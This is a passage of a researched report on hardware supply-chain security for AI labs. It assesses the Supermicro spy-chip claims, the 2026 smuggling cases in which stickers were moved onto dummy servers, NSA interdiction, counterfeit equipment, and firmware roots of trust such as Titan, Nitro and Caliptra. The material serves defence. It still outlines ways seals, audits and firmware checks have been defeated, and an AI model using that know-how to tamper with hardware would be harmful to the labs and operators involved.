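Most of the other specialists whose reactions are on record were not convinced. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021), Tait objected to the "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and said Bloomberg should have published documents or not run the story. The NSA, which had called itself "befuddled" by the 2018 article, said it could not confirm the new claims. Supermicro said the US government had never contacted it about any of the alleged investigations. This is weak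 evidence against the claims, because five former officials had told Bloomberg that the FBI was monitoring some Supermicro workers from about 2012, and the FBI would have been very unlikely to tell their employer.

### Testing the story against the evidence

None of the alleged chips had appeared in public by February 2021, as Hackett noted, and this counts heavily against tampering on a large scale. If Chinese factories had put chips on boards for almost 30 companies, there would have been many altered boards, and some would later have reached the second-hand market. After October 2018, anyone with a Supermicro board and a microscope had a reason to look for a spy chip, because finding one would have made a researcher's career, so one would expect a photograph within months.

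It counts much less against a targeted operation. In 2021, Bloomberg described chips on "small batches" of boards. If there were only a few dozen, investigators and victims might hold them all, and neither would have much reason to show one publicly. One of Schneier's commenters claimed that a senior engineer at a defence company had seen a couple of the boards. An anonymous comment like this is very weak evidence, but a small secret operation might well leave only evidence of this kind.

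Another of Schneier's commenters objected to the targeted version, arguing that many ordinary workers would notice if a factory made a separate version of a board for certain customers. Secrecy also only partly explains the lack of pictures, because Bloomberg's own source had seen photographs and X-rays. Many people were willing to talk, but none seems to have given the reporters an image they could publish, although handing over a classified file is riskier than describing it.

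The companies' denials are strong evidence against Bloomberg's claims about Apple and Amazon. A company that had found spy chips and wanted to keep them secret would probably have declined to comment or said something vague. Apple instead issued a broad denial, said it was under no gag order and wrote to Congress. If these statements were false, Apple risked severe penalties. The story could still be true if a few employees had kept the discovery from everyone who wrote the denials. But that would have had to happen at both companies, and at Apple the secret would have had to survive a year of internal investigations prompted by Bloomberg's questions. The denials are no evidence either way about victims that Bloomberg didn't name.

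Some of the official statements are stronger evidence than others. DHS might not have known about a secret FBI investigation, so it could have lacked evidence even if the story was true. Wray could be expected to refuse to confirm or deny the story whether or not it was true. The statements from Joyce and Coats count for more, because the NSA and the intelligence director's office ought to have known about a major Chinese operation against American companies.

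The government's later behaviour fits poorly with the 2018 story. Bloomberg reported that officials had left many Supermicro servers in place, though away from classified networks, to avoid alerting the attackers while they studied them. This could explain why the government kept buying from Supermicro before the article appeared in October 2018, but not why it continued afterwards, when any attackers would have known they had been discovered. The Pentagon and NASA were still customers in 2021, and Supermicro was not on any list of prohibited suppliers, according to Pixel Envy. Supermicro continued to deny the story, but moved manufacturing out of China in response to customers' worries.

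Attackers who could bribe four factories could more simply have had altered firmware loaded onto the boards, which makes the story less likely from the start. But the implants in the NSA's leaked catalogue suggest that intelligence services sometimes choose the harder method.

Bloomberg's refusal to retract is weak evidence that the story is true. A publisher whose sources were sincerely mistaken would also stand by its story, because nobody can prove that a secret event didn't happen. Robertson and Riley's omissions in 2021 are more informative. After more than two years and over 50 interviews, they had nothing new about Apple or Amazon, their two most important cases. Pixel Envy also noted that no other news organisation had confirmed the story. With so many officials apparently willing to talk, rivals should have been able to find at least a few.

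Bloomberg's story could be wrong even if its sources were honest. The best argument for it is that 17 people are unlikely to have invented the same story, but FitzPatrick suggests that accounts of several real events became mixed together as people repeated them. American intelligence may have learned in 2014 that China planned to tamper with servers, and the FBI may have warned companies. Amazon may have received a report about what implants could do, or found counterfeit or badly repaired parts on Elemental's boards. Apple did find an infected server. People who each knew about one of these events could have confirmed part of the story, and the reporters could have put the parts together wrongly. Tait's simpler guess was that briefings about the 2016 firmware update had passed through so many people that they became a story about tiny chips.

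Little has emerged since to support the story. Guo and Tomlinson cite no case of a state putting a back door in a server, though a confirmed one at Supermicro would have been the obvious example. Fortune (2026) covers new allegations involving Supermicro, but they concern smuggling, not planted chips.

### How well each claim stands up

| Claim | Best public support | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Spy chips reached almost 30 companies | Anonymous officials and others | Very unlikely on this scale |
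| Apple found spy chips | Three anonymous insiders and four officials | Unlikely, and a mix-up with the infected driver is plausible |
| Amazon found spy chips at Elemental and in Beijing | Anonymous insiders and a person who had seen images | Unlikely |
| A telecoms company's server had an implant in its Ethernet socket | One named source | Unproven |
| The Pentagon found altered startup code in 2010 | Six former officials, unnamed | Possible, and technically much easier than adding a chip |
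| Supermicro's update site delivered malware to Intel | Accounts of Intel's presentation and a partial acknowledgement by Supermicro | Likely |
| The FBI warned companies about added chips | Executives at 11 organisations, some of them named | Likely, though a warning doesn't prove that the chips existed |
| Small batches of boards had added chips | Named people repeating what others had told them | Possible, but without physical evidence |

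This evidence gives a lab little reason to choose another maker over Supermicro for fear of spy chips. The Intel case is more useful to a buyer, because attackers could misuse any maker's update site in the same way. Checking a download against the maker's published hash would catch the altered ZIP file only if the attackers couldn't change the hash too, so the buyer should get the hash through a separate channel.

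## Do serial numbers, labels and vendor records show where a server has been?

Serial numbers, labels and vendor records show where a server has been only if the people who applied and checked them were honest and careful. They work well for detecting lost boxes and wrong deliveries but much less well for detecting deception by insiders, as two criminal cases from 2026 suggest. Both cases involve Supermicro servers that smugglers allegedly sent to China while the paperwork placed them elsewhere.

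### What the records establish

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who held an object, when, and what they did with it. For a server, it should start at the factory and gain a new entry each time the machine changes hands. Even one night missing from the record is a serious gap, because someone can rewrite a flash chip in less time.

The maker gives each server a serial number and records the model, the parts and the customer. A buyer who looks up the number can confirm that the maker built such a machine and find out which customer it was for. But usually the only links between that record and the delivered machine are a sticker and a copy of the number in the machine's memory, which someone with the right access can often rewrite.

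A numbered seal on a crate is meant to show that nobody has opened it since the sender closed it. The recipient has to learn the number separately from the shipment, or a thief could fit a new seal and change the paperwork to match. In the 1990s Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested dozens of types of seal and found that a practised person could defeat them quickly with ordinary tools.

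Shipping records don't confirm what is in a box, because the driver signs for it without looking inside. An auditor who opens boxes can check their contents, but the audit's value depends on who chose the auditor, who picked the boxes and whether anyone switched a machine on.

Even a perfect chain of custody covers only provenance, because an authorised technician could still have altered the firmware during an ordinary shift.

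### The dummy servers

The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to evade that rule: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how servers were allegedly diverted to China. A company in Southeast Asia, called only "Company-1", ordered the servers as if for its own use. The maker shipped them, often after assembly in the United States, to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives supplied false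 documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department's account puts a value on diverted servers only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, at least $510 million, though headlines often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. The Wire China (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025, so its orders were large enough for Supermicro to look into.

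Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, but Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports that the auditor was once allegedly enjoying himself elsewhere when he received photographs of the servers he was supposed to be checking.

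Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, in the warehouses to stand in for machines already in China. Some appeared in an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and some again when the US Department of Commerce inspected that December. Before the second visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they stuck on the dummies and their boxes. They then packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

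It is unclear how well this worked on the government. The Justice Department calls it an attempt to pass the inspection, while Supermicro's chief executive wrote that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as his own staff (Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*). Plugging in a single dummy would have exposed it. Comparing a sticker with a list checks only the sticker, so a stronger test would verify the machine's identity using a secret key inside one of its chips.

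### The case in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people over a separate scheme. Eight of them, the number given in some headlines, face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports, and the ninth faces charges in a related case about money taken from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026).

The servers contained Nvidia's B300 GPUs. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document who would use the machines and for what, and agree not to resell them. If an order exceeded eight servers, staff from both Nvidia and Supermicro had to visit the site.

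Prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese trading company, got onto the whitelist. It ordered 130 servers through Albatron, a Supermicro distributor, and claimed it would install them in space rented from Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the trade publication Digitimes, reports that ordering through Albatron kept Supermicro from examining Flying Tiger's finances. Domino Theory gives the same explanation but also takes it from Digitimes, so it isn't independent confirmation.

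Chief Telecom didn't have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers, and the defendants allegedly knew it. A typical server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the order would have needed nearly two megawatts, not counting cooling. Anyone who compared that with the building's power supply would have seen the problem. Instead, an Nvidia distribution manager named Chang (not the Chang in the American case) allegedly told Nvidia that the required verification was done and asked it to approve the order.

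AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the servers reached Chinese customers, with 50 going through Indonesia, 16 directly to China and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officials stopped the other 56 after noticing irregularities in the paperwork or shipment. Prosecutors also allege that some defendants set up fake websites to support the false story.

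The prosecutors described the controls at both companies as rigorous and did not blame their written rules. Two of the accused were sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, and another was a project manager at Chief Telecom. A site visit is a good check only if someone other than the person seeking the sale confirms that it happened.

Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. A few days before the charges, it had announced that it had dismissed several employees after an internal investigation.

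Nvidia has also worked on a check that relies less on staff. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. A dummy server couldn't send these messages. But the operator has to install the software and keep the machine connected, which smugglers are unlikely to do.

### Charged or convicted?

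Reports disagree about Sun mainly because his legal status changed during the year. Articles from March to early October correctly describe him as charged. On 8 October he pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts, including obstruction of justice and the conspiracies over exports, smuggling and fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story. His plea makes the basic account of the scheme much more credible, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Steven Chang did.

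The number of defendants is also confusing, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), published on 8 December, also refers to three people, but not the same three. Shuwei "Sam" Shao has joined Liaw and Chang, and Sun has already pleaded guilty. The department now links the diverted servers to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes Shao as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed.

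| Defendant | Position | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Contractor and broker | Pleaded guilty on 8 October |
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Supermicro co-founder | Charged, denies the allegations |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Manager at Supermicro in Taiwan | Charged, and a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case in March |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Head of a Chinese electronics company | Charged in the new indictment |
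| Eight people in Taiwan | Staff of Nvidia, Supermicro and several Taiwanese firms | Indicted in August for breach of trust and forgery |
| A ninth person in Taiwan | Head of an electronics company | Indicted over the distributor's money |

*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports Liaw's denial. His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but the source, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), is not strong, and the new indictment could change the date again. In Taiwan, prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of the nine. The head of Flying Tiger, who allegedly received more than $21.2 million, was still at large in August and had not been indicted.

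Supermicro is not a defendant in the American case. It ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two men charged in March.

### What the cases mean for a lab

These servers allegedly went to China, and nothing in either case suggests that anyone altered them. Nobody has shown that altered machines reached an AI lab. The cases are evidence only about how far a buyer can rely on labels, audits and insiders.

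Company-1 and Flying Tiger allegedly took part in the deception, so the seller's auditors were working against the people who controlled the warehouse. A lab, by contrast, wants to know the truth about its own servers and can open any of them. Moving a sticker onto a machine that doesn't work would not fool a customer about to train a model on it.

A lab that leases or rents is in a weaker position, closer to that of Supermicro's compliance team. It may get only a spreadsheet of serial numbers and a statement that someone else inspected the racks. It should ask who the inspector was, who paid them and whether they turned on the machines.

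The cases also show that paperwork from different companies can agree and still be false. In Taiwan, a buyer, a distributor, a data-centre employee and managers at both vendors allegedly supported the same false account. An attacker who wanted an hour alone with a lab's rack would need far fewer accomplices, perhaps only one person at a warehouse.

These schemes were large, though, and people noticed them. Supermicro's staff placed holds, Taiwan's customs officers stopped 56 servers, and cameras filmed the hair dryer. Smugglers have to move many machines to make money, which gives investigators many chances to catch them, but someone tampering with three servers for espionage would leave much less to notice.

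### Interdiction by governments

The best-documented case of tampering in transit is the NSA's interception of network equipment. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. In the newsletter, a manager described how staff took intercepted shipments to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" and returned them to the post. Photographs showed people carefully opening a Cisco box. The manager wrote that one implant had contacted the NSA several months after installation and given it access to the target's network.

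This is much stronger evidence than there is for Bloomberg's Supermicro story, because NSA staff wrote it for their colleagues. It shows that interdiction worked on real targets and that the recipients did not notice in time. But it covers routers and similar equipment sent to foreign intelligence targets, and it doesn't show how often the NSA failed.

Cisco later said that it shipped equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them, so that an interceptor wouldn't know which boxes to open. A large AI lab can't easily copy this, because few sites could plausibly receive several hundred liquid-cooled racks, and the building's power connection is often public knowledge years in advance. A buyer of a few servers could do it cheaply.

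In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments that they thought might be diverted to China. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro AI servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging, and some trackers were inside the servers. Dell told Reuters it wasn't aware of any such programme, and Supermicro would not discuss its security practices.

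A tracker of this kind needs only a battery and a radio and doesn't have to touch the server's data, so it is far easier to build than an implant that takes over a BMC. But if the report is right, people have added hidden electronics to current AI servers between the factory and the customer, and the customer's delivery papers would not have mentioned it. Resellers found some of the devices, reportedly by taking the servers apart. A lab could do the same with a few machines from each delivery.

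The trackers also complicate a lab's response to an unexpected device, which could be a foreign implant, a customs tracker or a harmless part missing from the documentation. To preserve evidence, the lab should photograph the device and leave it in place until it has asked both the vendor and the authorities about it.

### Brokers and used equipment

Buying through a broker adds at least one more party to the chain of custody, often one that has no contract with the manufacturer. The broker may not know where its stock came from and has a reason not to ask.

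The clearest documented case concerns Cisco network equipment, which AI data centres also use. Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, bought old or low-grade devices from suppliers in China and Hong Kong who had modified them to pass as new, more expensive models. The devices came with convincing Cisco labels, boxes and manuals. Aksoy sold them through at least 19 companies and many online storefronts, and some of the devices ended up in hospitals, schools and military systems. A US court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2024. His motive was money, but his customers put the equipment on sensitive networks without knowing who had worked on it.

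Counterfeiters sometimes have to defeat security checks just to make a fake run. In 2020 the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco switches that had failed after a software update. It found no back door in either, but one switch bypassed Cisco's check on startup software by exploiting a flaw that the researchers believed was new. A spy could use the same trick, and a buyer who saw the switch start normally would have little reason to suspect tampering.

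Usage records can be false too. In early 2025 the German publication heise reported that dealers had sold used Seagate hard drives as new after someone had reset their ordinary usage counters. A second, deeper log, which the sellers had not erased, still showed the earlier use, which for some drives was tens of thousands of hours. Buyers of used servers should therefore ask which counters a seller can reset, and compare them with any that the seller can't.

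Well-documented counterfeits of data-centre accelerators are harder to find. The nearest cases involve gaming cards. Repair shops have received Nvidia RTX 4090s that were resold after someone removed the GPU and memory. A buyer discovers this fraud when the card fails to start. Worn or repaired accelerators that still work are harder to spot, and there are many of them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. There is no public evidence that these chips return to Western buyers, but a repaired card's appearance may not reveal its history.

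Diverted servers also create problems for buyers if they reach the second-hand market. The paperwork for the 74 machines in the Taiwanese case lists them in a Taiwanese data centre. Before the investigation, a buyer who checked one of their serial numbers with the vendor might well have received a clean but false history. Nvidia has said that it offers no service or support for diverted systems (Fortune, 2026), so the new owner could also struggle to get repairs.

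The most practical risk with a used server is probably what the last user left on it. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a Supermicro server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the machine. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, IBM had removed the account but not the altered firmware. IBM had a procedure for cleaning machines between customers, while a broker reselling a bankrupt start-up's servers may only wipe the disks.

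## What do cloud companies gain by designing their own boards?

A cloud company that designs its own server boards gains control over their firmware and has an exact record of what each board should contain. It gains much less control over the chips, most of which come from the same suppliers and factories that serve everyone else.

### What changes when the buyer owns the design

A cloud company that designs its own boards can leave out parts it doesn't need. An OEM's board has to suit many customers, so it often has connectors, debugging ports and management features that a particular buyer never uses. Google removes debugging ports from its boards, makes the serial consoles read-only, and lets the BMC accept only two encrypted protocols while the machine is on. Monta Elkins's chip took over a firewall by sending commands through its serial port, which a read-only console would have prevented.

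The designer also holds the design files, which list every part, its position and the tracks that should connect to it. An inspector can compare X-rays and electrical tests of a finished board with these files. An OEM's customer usually can't, because the OEM keeps the files to itself. D'Antoine found an odd component on a Supermicro board and X-rayed it, but the board's designer could have looked the part up instead. The files only help if somebody checks boards against them, and the cloud companies don't say in their hardware descriptions how many finished boards they inspect.

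The main gain is probably control of the firmware. Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne (2018), in *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices*, define a device's firmware owner as whoever controls what firmware may run on it, which may be neither the company that bought the device nor the one that houses it. On an ordinary server, the firmware owner is usually the maker. Supermicro's customers couldn't replace its signing key or repair its faulty update check, so they had to wait through three rounds of patches. A company with its own keys can sign a fix as soon as it has one and make its machines refuse the old version.

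### Who checks what before the server starts

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each add a security chip or card that checks the firmware of other parts. Google and Amazon hold the main processors in reset (powered, but running nothing) until the check passes.

| Design | What does the checking | What it checks | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Titan | A chip between a processor and its flash | The startup firmware of a CPU, BMC or accelerator | That processor |
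| Amazon's Nitro | A separate card, the Nitro Controller | CPU startup code, BMC firmware and all other system firmware | The CPUs and the BMC |
| Microsoft's Cerberus | A chip on the connection to the flash | Firmware of the host, BMC and peripherals | Microsoft's summary doesn't specify a processor |
| Caliptra, passive mode | A block inside a larger chip | Its own firmware, while recording hashes of the rest | Caliptra's own firmware |
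| Caliptra, subsystem mode | A block inside a larger chip | Its own firmware and the larger chip's | The larger chip's control firmware |

According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan first runs code from its own read-only memory, tests that memory for tampering and verifies the signature on its own firmware. It then reads the other processor's flash and checks Google's signature on the contents. Titan also checks the signature on any update before letting anyone write it to the flash, whereas the BMC on the Supermicro boards that Binarly attacked checked its own updates.

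According to Google's account of boot integrity, each machine in its network needs a secret credential to communicate with the others, and Titan decrypts it only if the machine has started approved software. A server whose firmware someone altered in a warehouse would therefore never receive any work. When Google finds a flaw, it can issue new credentials that only patched machines can decrypt, which also defeats downgrade attacks.

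Google's Titan chips get their identities at an outside company's packaging plant, where a corrupt worker could do great damage. Google therefore automates the process in a locked room with nobody inside. Each chip generates its own secret, which is never exposed to the factory equipment, and Google stores the matching public key in a database. A chip swapped in from elsewhere wouldn't be in the database.

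**Nitro** uses a card with its own processor for this job, designed by Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the card first checks its own startup code. If that code has changed, the card can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes the server out of service. Otherwise, the card checks the rest of the server's firmware and signals a second device, the Nitro Security Chip, to release the CPUs and the BMC.

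The Security Chip keeps working after startup. It intercepts attempts to write to the board's flash, so even a customer who rents a whole machine and has full rights on it can't change the firmware. It can also block the fast connection between the BMC and the CPU, one of the routes that older ASPEED chips left open.

Cerberus, a security chip Microsoft announced in 2017, intercepts the host's requests to the flash chip. The first blueprint covered only motherboard firmware, according to SiliconANGLE (2017), but Microsoft now says Cerberus also covers network cards and other peripherals. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* explains that the security chip compares firmware with a list of authorised versions and reports to a central service, which decides whether the server may join Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

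Titan and Cerberus share a weakness because they are separate chips from the processor. An implant like Trammell Hudson's, placed on the track between the security chip and the processor, could alter data after the security chip has checked it. Google concedes that an attacker can bypass an external chip by tampering with this connection. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts Caliptra, writes that a physical attacker needs only "reasonable skill".

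Caliptra puts the root of trust inside the CPU, GPU or other chip that it protects. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022 and publish the design for any chipmaker to use. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre.

Caliptra's protection depends on which mode the chipmaker uses. In passive mode, Caliptra keeps a trustworthy record of what the chip loaded, but the chip's other code has to refuse bad firmware. In subsystem mode, which arrived with version 2.0 in 2025, Caliptra itself can authorise the firmware. A buyer considering a chip with Caliptra should therefore ask which mode it runs in.

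Caliptra's own firmware must have two signatures, one from the chipmaker and one from the device's owner. If the chip's fuses contain a fingerprint of the owner's key, Caliptra will not start firmware without that owner's signature. If the fuses are blank, it accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware file and only reports which key it was. The second signature is therefore of little use unless the owner sets the fuses or reads the report.

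### What cloud companies still buy from others

A custom board doesn't change who makes the chips. TSMC fabricates Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and nearly all the fast memory in accelerators comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Contract manufacturers such as Quanta and Foxconn assemble servers for both cloud companies and OEMs. A change inside a chip, like the one Yang and colleagues made, would pass every check in the table because the firmware would be genuine.

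Cloud companies also buy most of their CPUs from Intel and AMD, so designing their own boards doesn't protect them from flaws like the one in AMD's microcode check. Google does have some protection if a CPU's own check fails, because its Titan chip checks the startup flash.

BMCs vary more. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes Hydra, a BMC that Microsoft designed with a built-in root of trust. AWS refers to the BMC "if present", so some Nitro servers apparently don't have one. But given ASPEED's market share, many cloud servers probably contain the same BMC chips as OEM servers.

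Cloud companies depend on others most heavily for accelerators. AWS said in 2024 that it was combining Nitro with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 (Rama, 2024), but those machines still contain Nvidia's boards and firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a device with secure boot runs only firmware its manufacturer has signed, and that several manufacturers make the components on each accelerator. AWS can therefore confirm that the firmware is Nvidia's but can't rewrite it.

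A custom motherboard also cannot add protections that the accelerator lacks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI labs against the most capable states, point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected mode in the CPU to isolate their memory and verify code. They add that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. Because security features take years to develop, they advise approaching accelerator makers while the makers are still designing a chip. Those makers are much more likely to listen to a cloud company that buys hundreds of thousands of GPUs than to a start-up.

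Cloud companies sometimes buy the whole board. Google does this for its X4 machines, but routes the BMC's management traffic through its own security processor so that it doesn't have to trust the maker's login or encryption. Other buyers could apply the same principle without designing a board, by putting a gateway in front of their BMCs.

### Are custom boards safer?

Cloud companies that design their own boards are probably better protected against altered or outdated firmware. Rewriting a flash chip in transit is one of the easiest attacks on a server, and a central check should catch it even if nobody notices a broken seal. The check would also have caught Binarly's altered images if it covered the whole flash chip and didn't rely on a table stored on the chip.

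These arguments rest on how the systems are designed, however, and nearly all the descriptions come from the companies themselves, which don't report how many altered servers their checks have caught or missed. Binarly could study Supermicro's firmware because anyone can download it and buy the boards, but outsiders can't buy a Nitro server to take apart. The small number of published flaws in Titan and Nitro is therefore weak evidence that they have few flaws.

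Google writes that roots of trust "are not immune to vulnerabilities", and it built Titan so that it could revoke flawed versions of the chip's firmware. Outsiders have had better access to Titan M, a related chip that Google put in its phones. In 2022, researchers at the security firm Quarkslab ran their own code on Titan M after finding an error that let them write one byte outside the permitted memory. The case shows that a custom security chip can contain an ordinary programming mistake. Such a mistake could be serious on a board like Google's or Amazon's, because everything else relies on the security chip. If a fleet uses one design, every machine could also have the same flaw.

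Some outside review exists. NCC Group, a security consultancy, examined Nitro in early 2023. AWS commissioned the review, which focused on whether Amazon's own staff could reach customers' data, so it has little bearing on tampering at a factory. Microsoft used to review the security of its hardware internally. In 2023, it joined Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, to set up OCP SAFE, a scheme in which approved outside firms do these reviews.

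Caliptra is the easiest of these designs for outsiders to examine. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers a version that predates the first full release. Bryankel (2025) writes in *Caliptra 2.1* that the project publishes its code, test cases and validation results with each release. A buyer still can't easily confirm that the circuit in a finished chip matches the published design. The founding companies also control the project, since they make up the committee that, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

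Ordinary buyers can get some of the same protection without a custom board. NCC Group lists products from Intel, Lattice and AMI that protect firmware flash much as Titan and Cerberus do, and AMD has committed to putting Caliptra in its server chips. The OEM or chipmaker usually decides which firmware these products accept, whereas a cloud company decides for itself and can keep any machine that fails the firmware check off its network.

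### Who controls the racks built for one lab?

Anthropic's TPU racks from Broadcom are partly like a cloud company's own hardware and partly like an OEM's. Google designed the TPUs, but the racks are going into sites that other companies own and operate. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory*, Anthropic used TPUs in Google's own data centres under an earlier deal, from October 2025. Google's usual checks presumably applied there.

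Whether the Broadcom racks come with those checks doesn't appear to be public. Google writes that Titan can protect an accelerator and that Caliptra is meant for chips including TPUs, so the racks may well contain one or both. But Titan depends on Google's central services to issue credentials, revoke old firmware and keep altered machines off the network. Somebody has to provide those services in a building that Google doesn't run. Without them, Titan can block unsigned firmware but do little else.

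Amazon extends this kind of protection to Outposts, the Nitro-based machines that customers keep on their own premises. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, Outposts have an extra security key to protect the encrypted drive that holds the firmware, and AWS still manages them remotely. Google could do something similar for Anthropic, but Google would then have a continuing role in machines that Anthropic leases from someone else.

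It also doesn't seem to be public who holds the firmware keys for these racks. Google is the most likely holder for the TPUs, because it designs them and presumably writes their firmware. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Broadcom also supplies networking parts for Google's next racks, so Broadcom may hold other keys.

If Google holds the signing keys, Anthropic gets fixes from the engineers who know the hardware best, but a rival AI developer decides what software runs beneath Anthropic's models. If only Anthropic holds them, the financing company owns racks that run only software Anthropic has signed, and those racks would be poor collateral if Anthropic stopped paying.

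Palmer and colleagues describe a way to transfer control that might suit a lease. The device records its current firmware owner, the previous one and a named successor, and whether the previous owner may take control back. A reversible transfer would protect the lender, but it would also let the previous owner take back control in the middle of the lease. Requiring both parties' signatures, as Caliptra does for its own firmware, would stop either from changing the firmware alone, though either could then delay an urgent fix.

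A lab that designs its own accelerator can decide, before the chip is made, which root of trust it uses and who can sign its firmware. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 gigawatts of accelerators and racks designed by OpenAI. 鲍's Chinese news article *Anthropic自研芯片落子* describes their chip, Jalapeño, as made for inference, and adds that Anthropic has hired the founder of Google's custom chip business to build its own design team. OpenAI argued in 2024 that accelerators should be able to prove their identity and that model weights should stay encrypted until they reach the chip. It doesn't seem to have published which root of trust Jalapeño uses, or whether Broadcom can sign its firmware. Designing the chip would let OpenAI be the only company able to sign the firmware, but would also make it responsible for mistakes that a more experienced chipmaker might have avoided.

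### OpenBMC on an OEM's server

A lab that can't design its own boards may still be able to replace some of the firmware on the ones it buys. OpenBMC's code is public, so a buyer can read it, remove features such as IPMI, and compile the result. If the build is repeatable, the buyer can also calculate the correct hash itself instead of relying on the maker's.

Buying a server that comes with OpenBMC doesn't give the buyer this control. An OEM normally adds its own code and signs the finished version. If the BMC accepts only the OEM's signature, the buyer can't install its own build. If the BMC accepts any build, an attacker can install one too. The buyer needs a server that checks signatures against the buyer's own key, which requires the maker's help.

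The maker may also have to supply details of the board, such as how its fans, sensors and power supplies connect to the BMC. Mistakes here can make a server overheat or fail to start. The maker might also refuse to support a machine running someone else's firmware. Replacing the BMC's firmware leaves the code in the CPU, network cards and GPUs unchanged.

OpenBMC has flaws too, including the critical ones that runZero disclosed in September 2026. A lab with its own key could have installed a fix as soon as the project released one, while other buyers waited for their OEMs. A lab ordering several hundred racks could reasonably ask for this arrangement, but it should ask before the factory builds the boards, because some chips store the accepted key's fingerprint in fuses that nobody can reset.

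## How can a server or accelerator prove its identity and firmware?

A server or accelerator can prove its identity by signing a message with a secret key that only one of its chips holds. If the message includes hashes of the firmware the device booted, the signature also shows what it is running. This exchange, called attestation, is probably a buyer's best way to detect altered firmware without opening the machine. It doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws, and it can't reveal parts that aren't measured.

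### The exchange, step by step

Products differ in the details, but most follow this sequence:

1. During manufacture, a chip receives a secret key or generates its own. Software can ask the chip to sign something with the key but can't read it.
2. The maker signs a certificate, a short file stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. Whenever the device starts, its root of trust computes a hash of the first stage of firmware and then runs that stage, which does the same for the next one. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
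4. The buyer's computer, acting as the verifier, sends the device a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The device signs the nonce and the measurements together and returns them with its certificate.
6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the maker's published fingerprints of genuine firmware.

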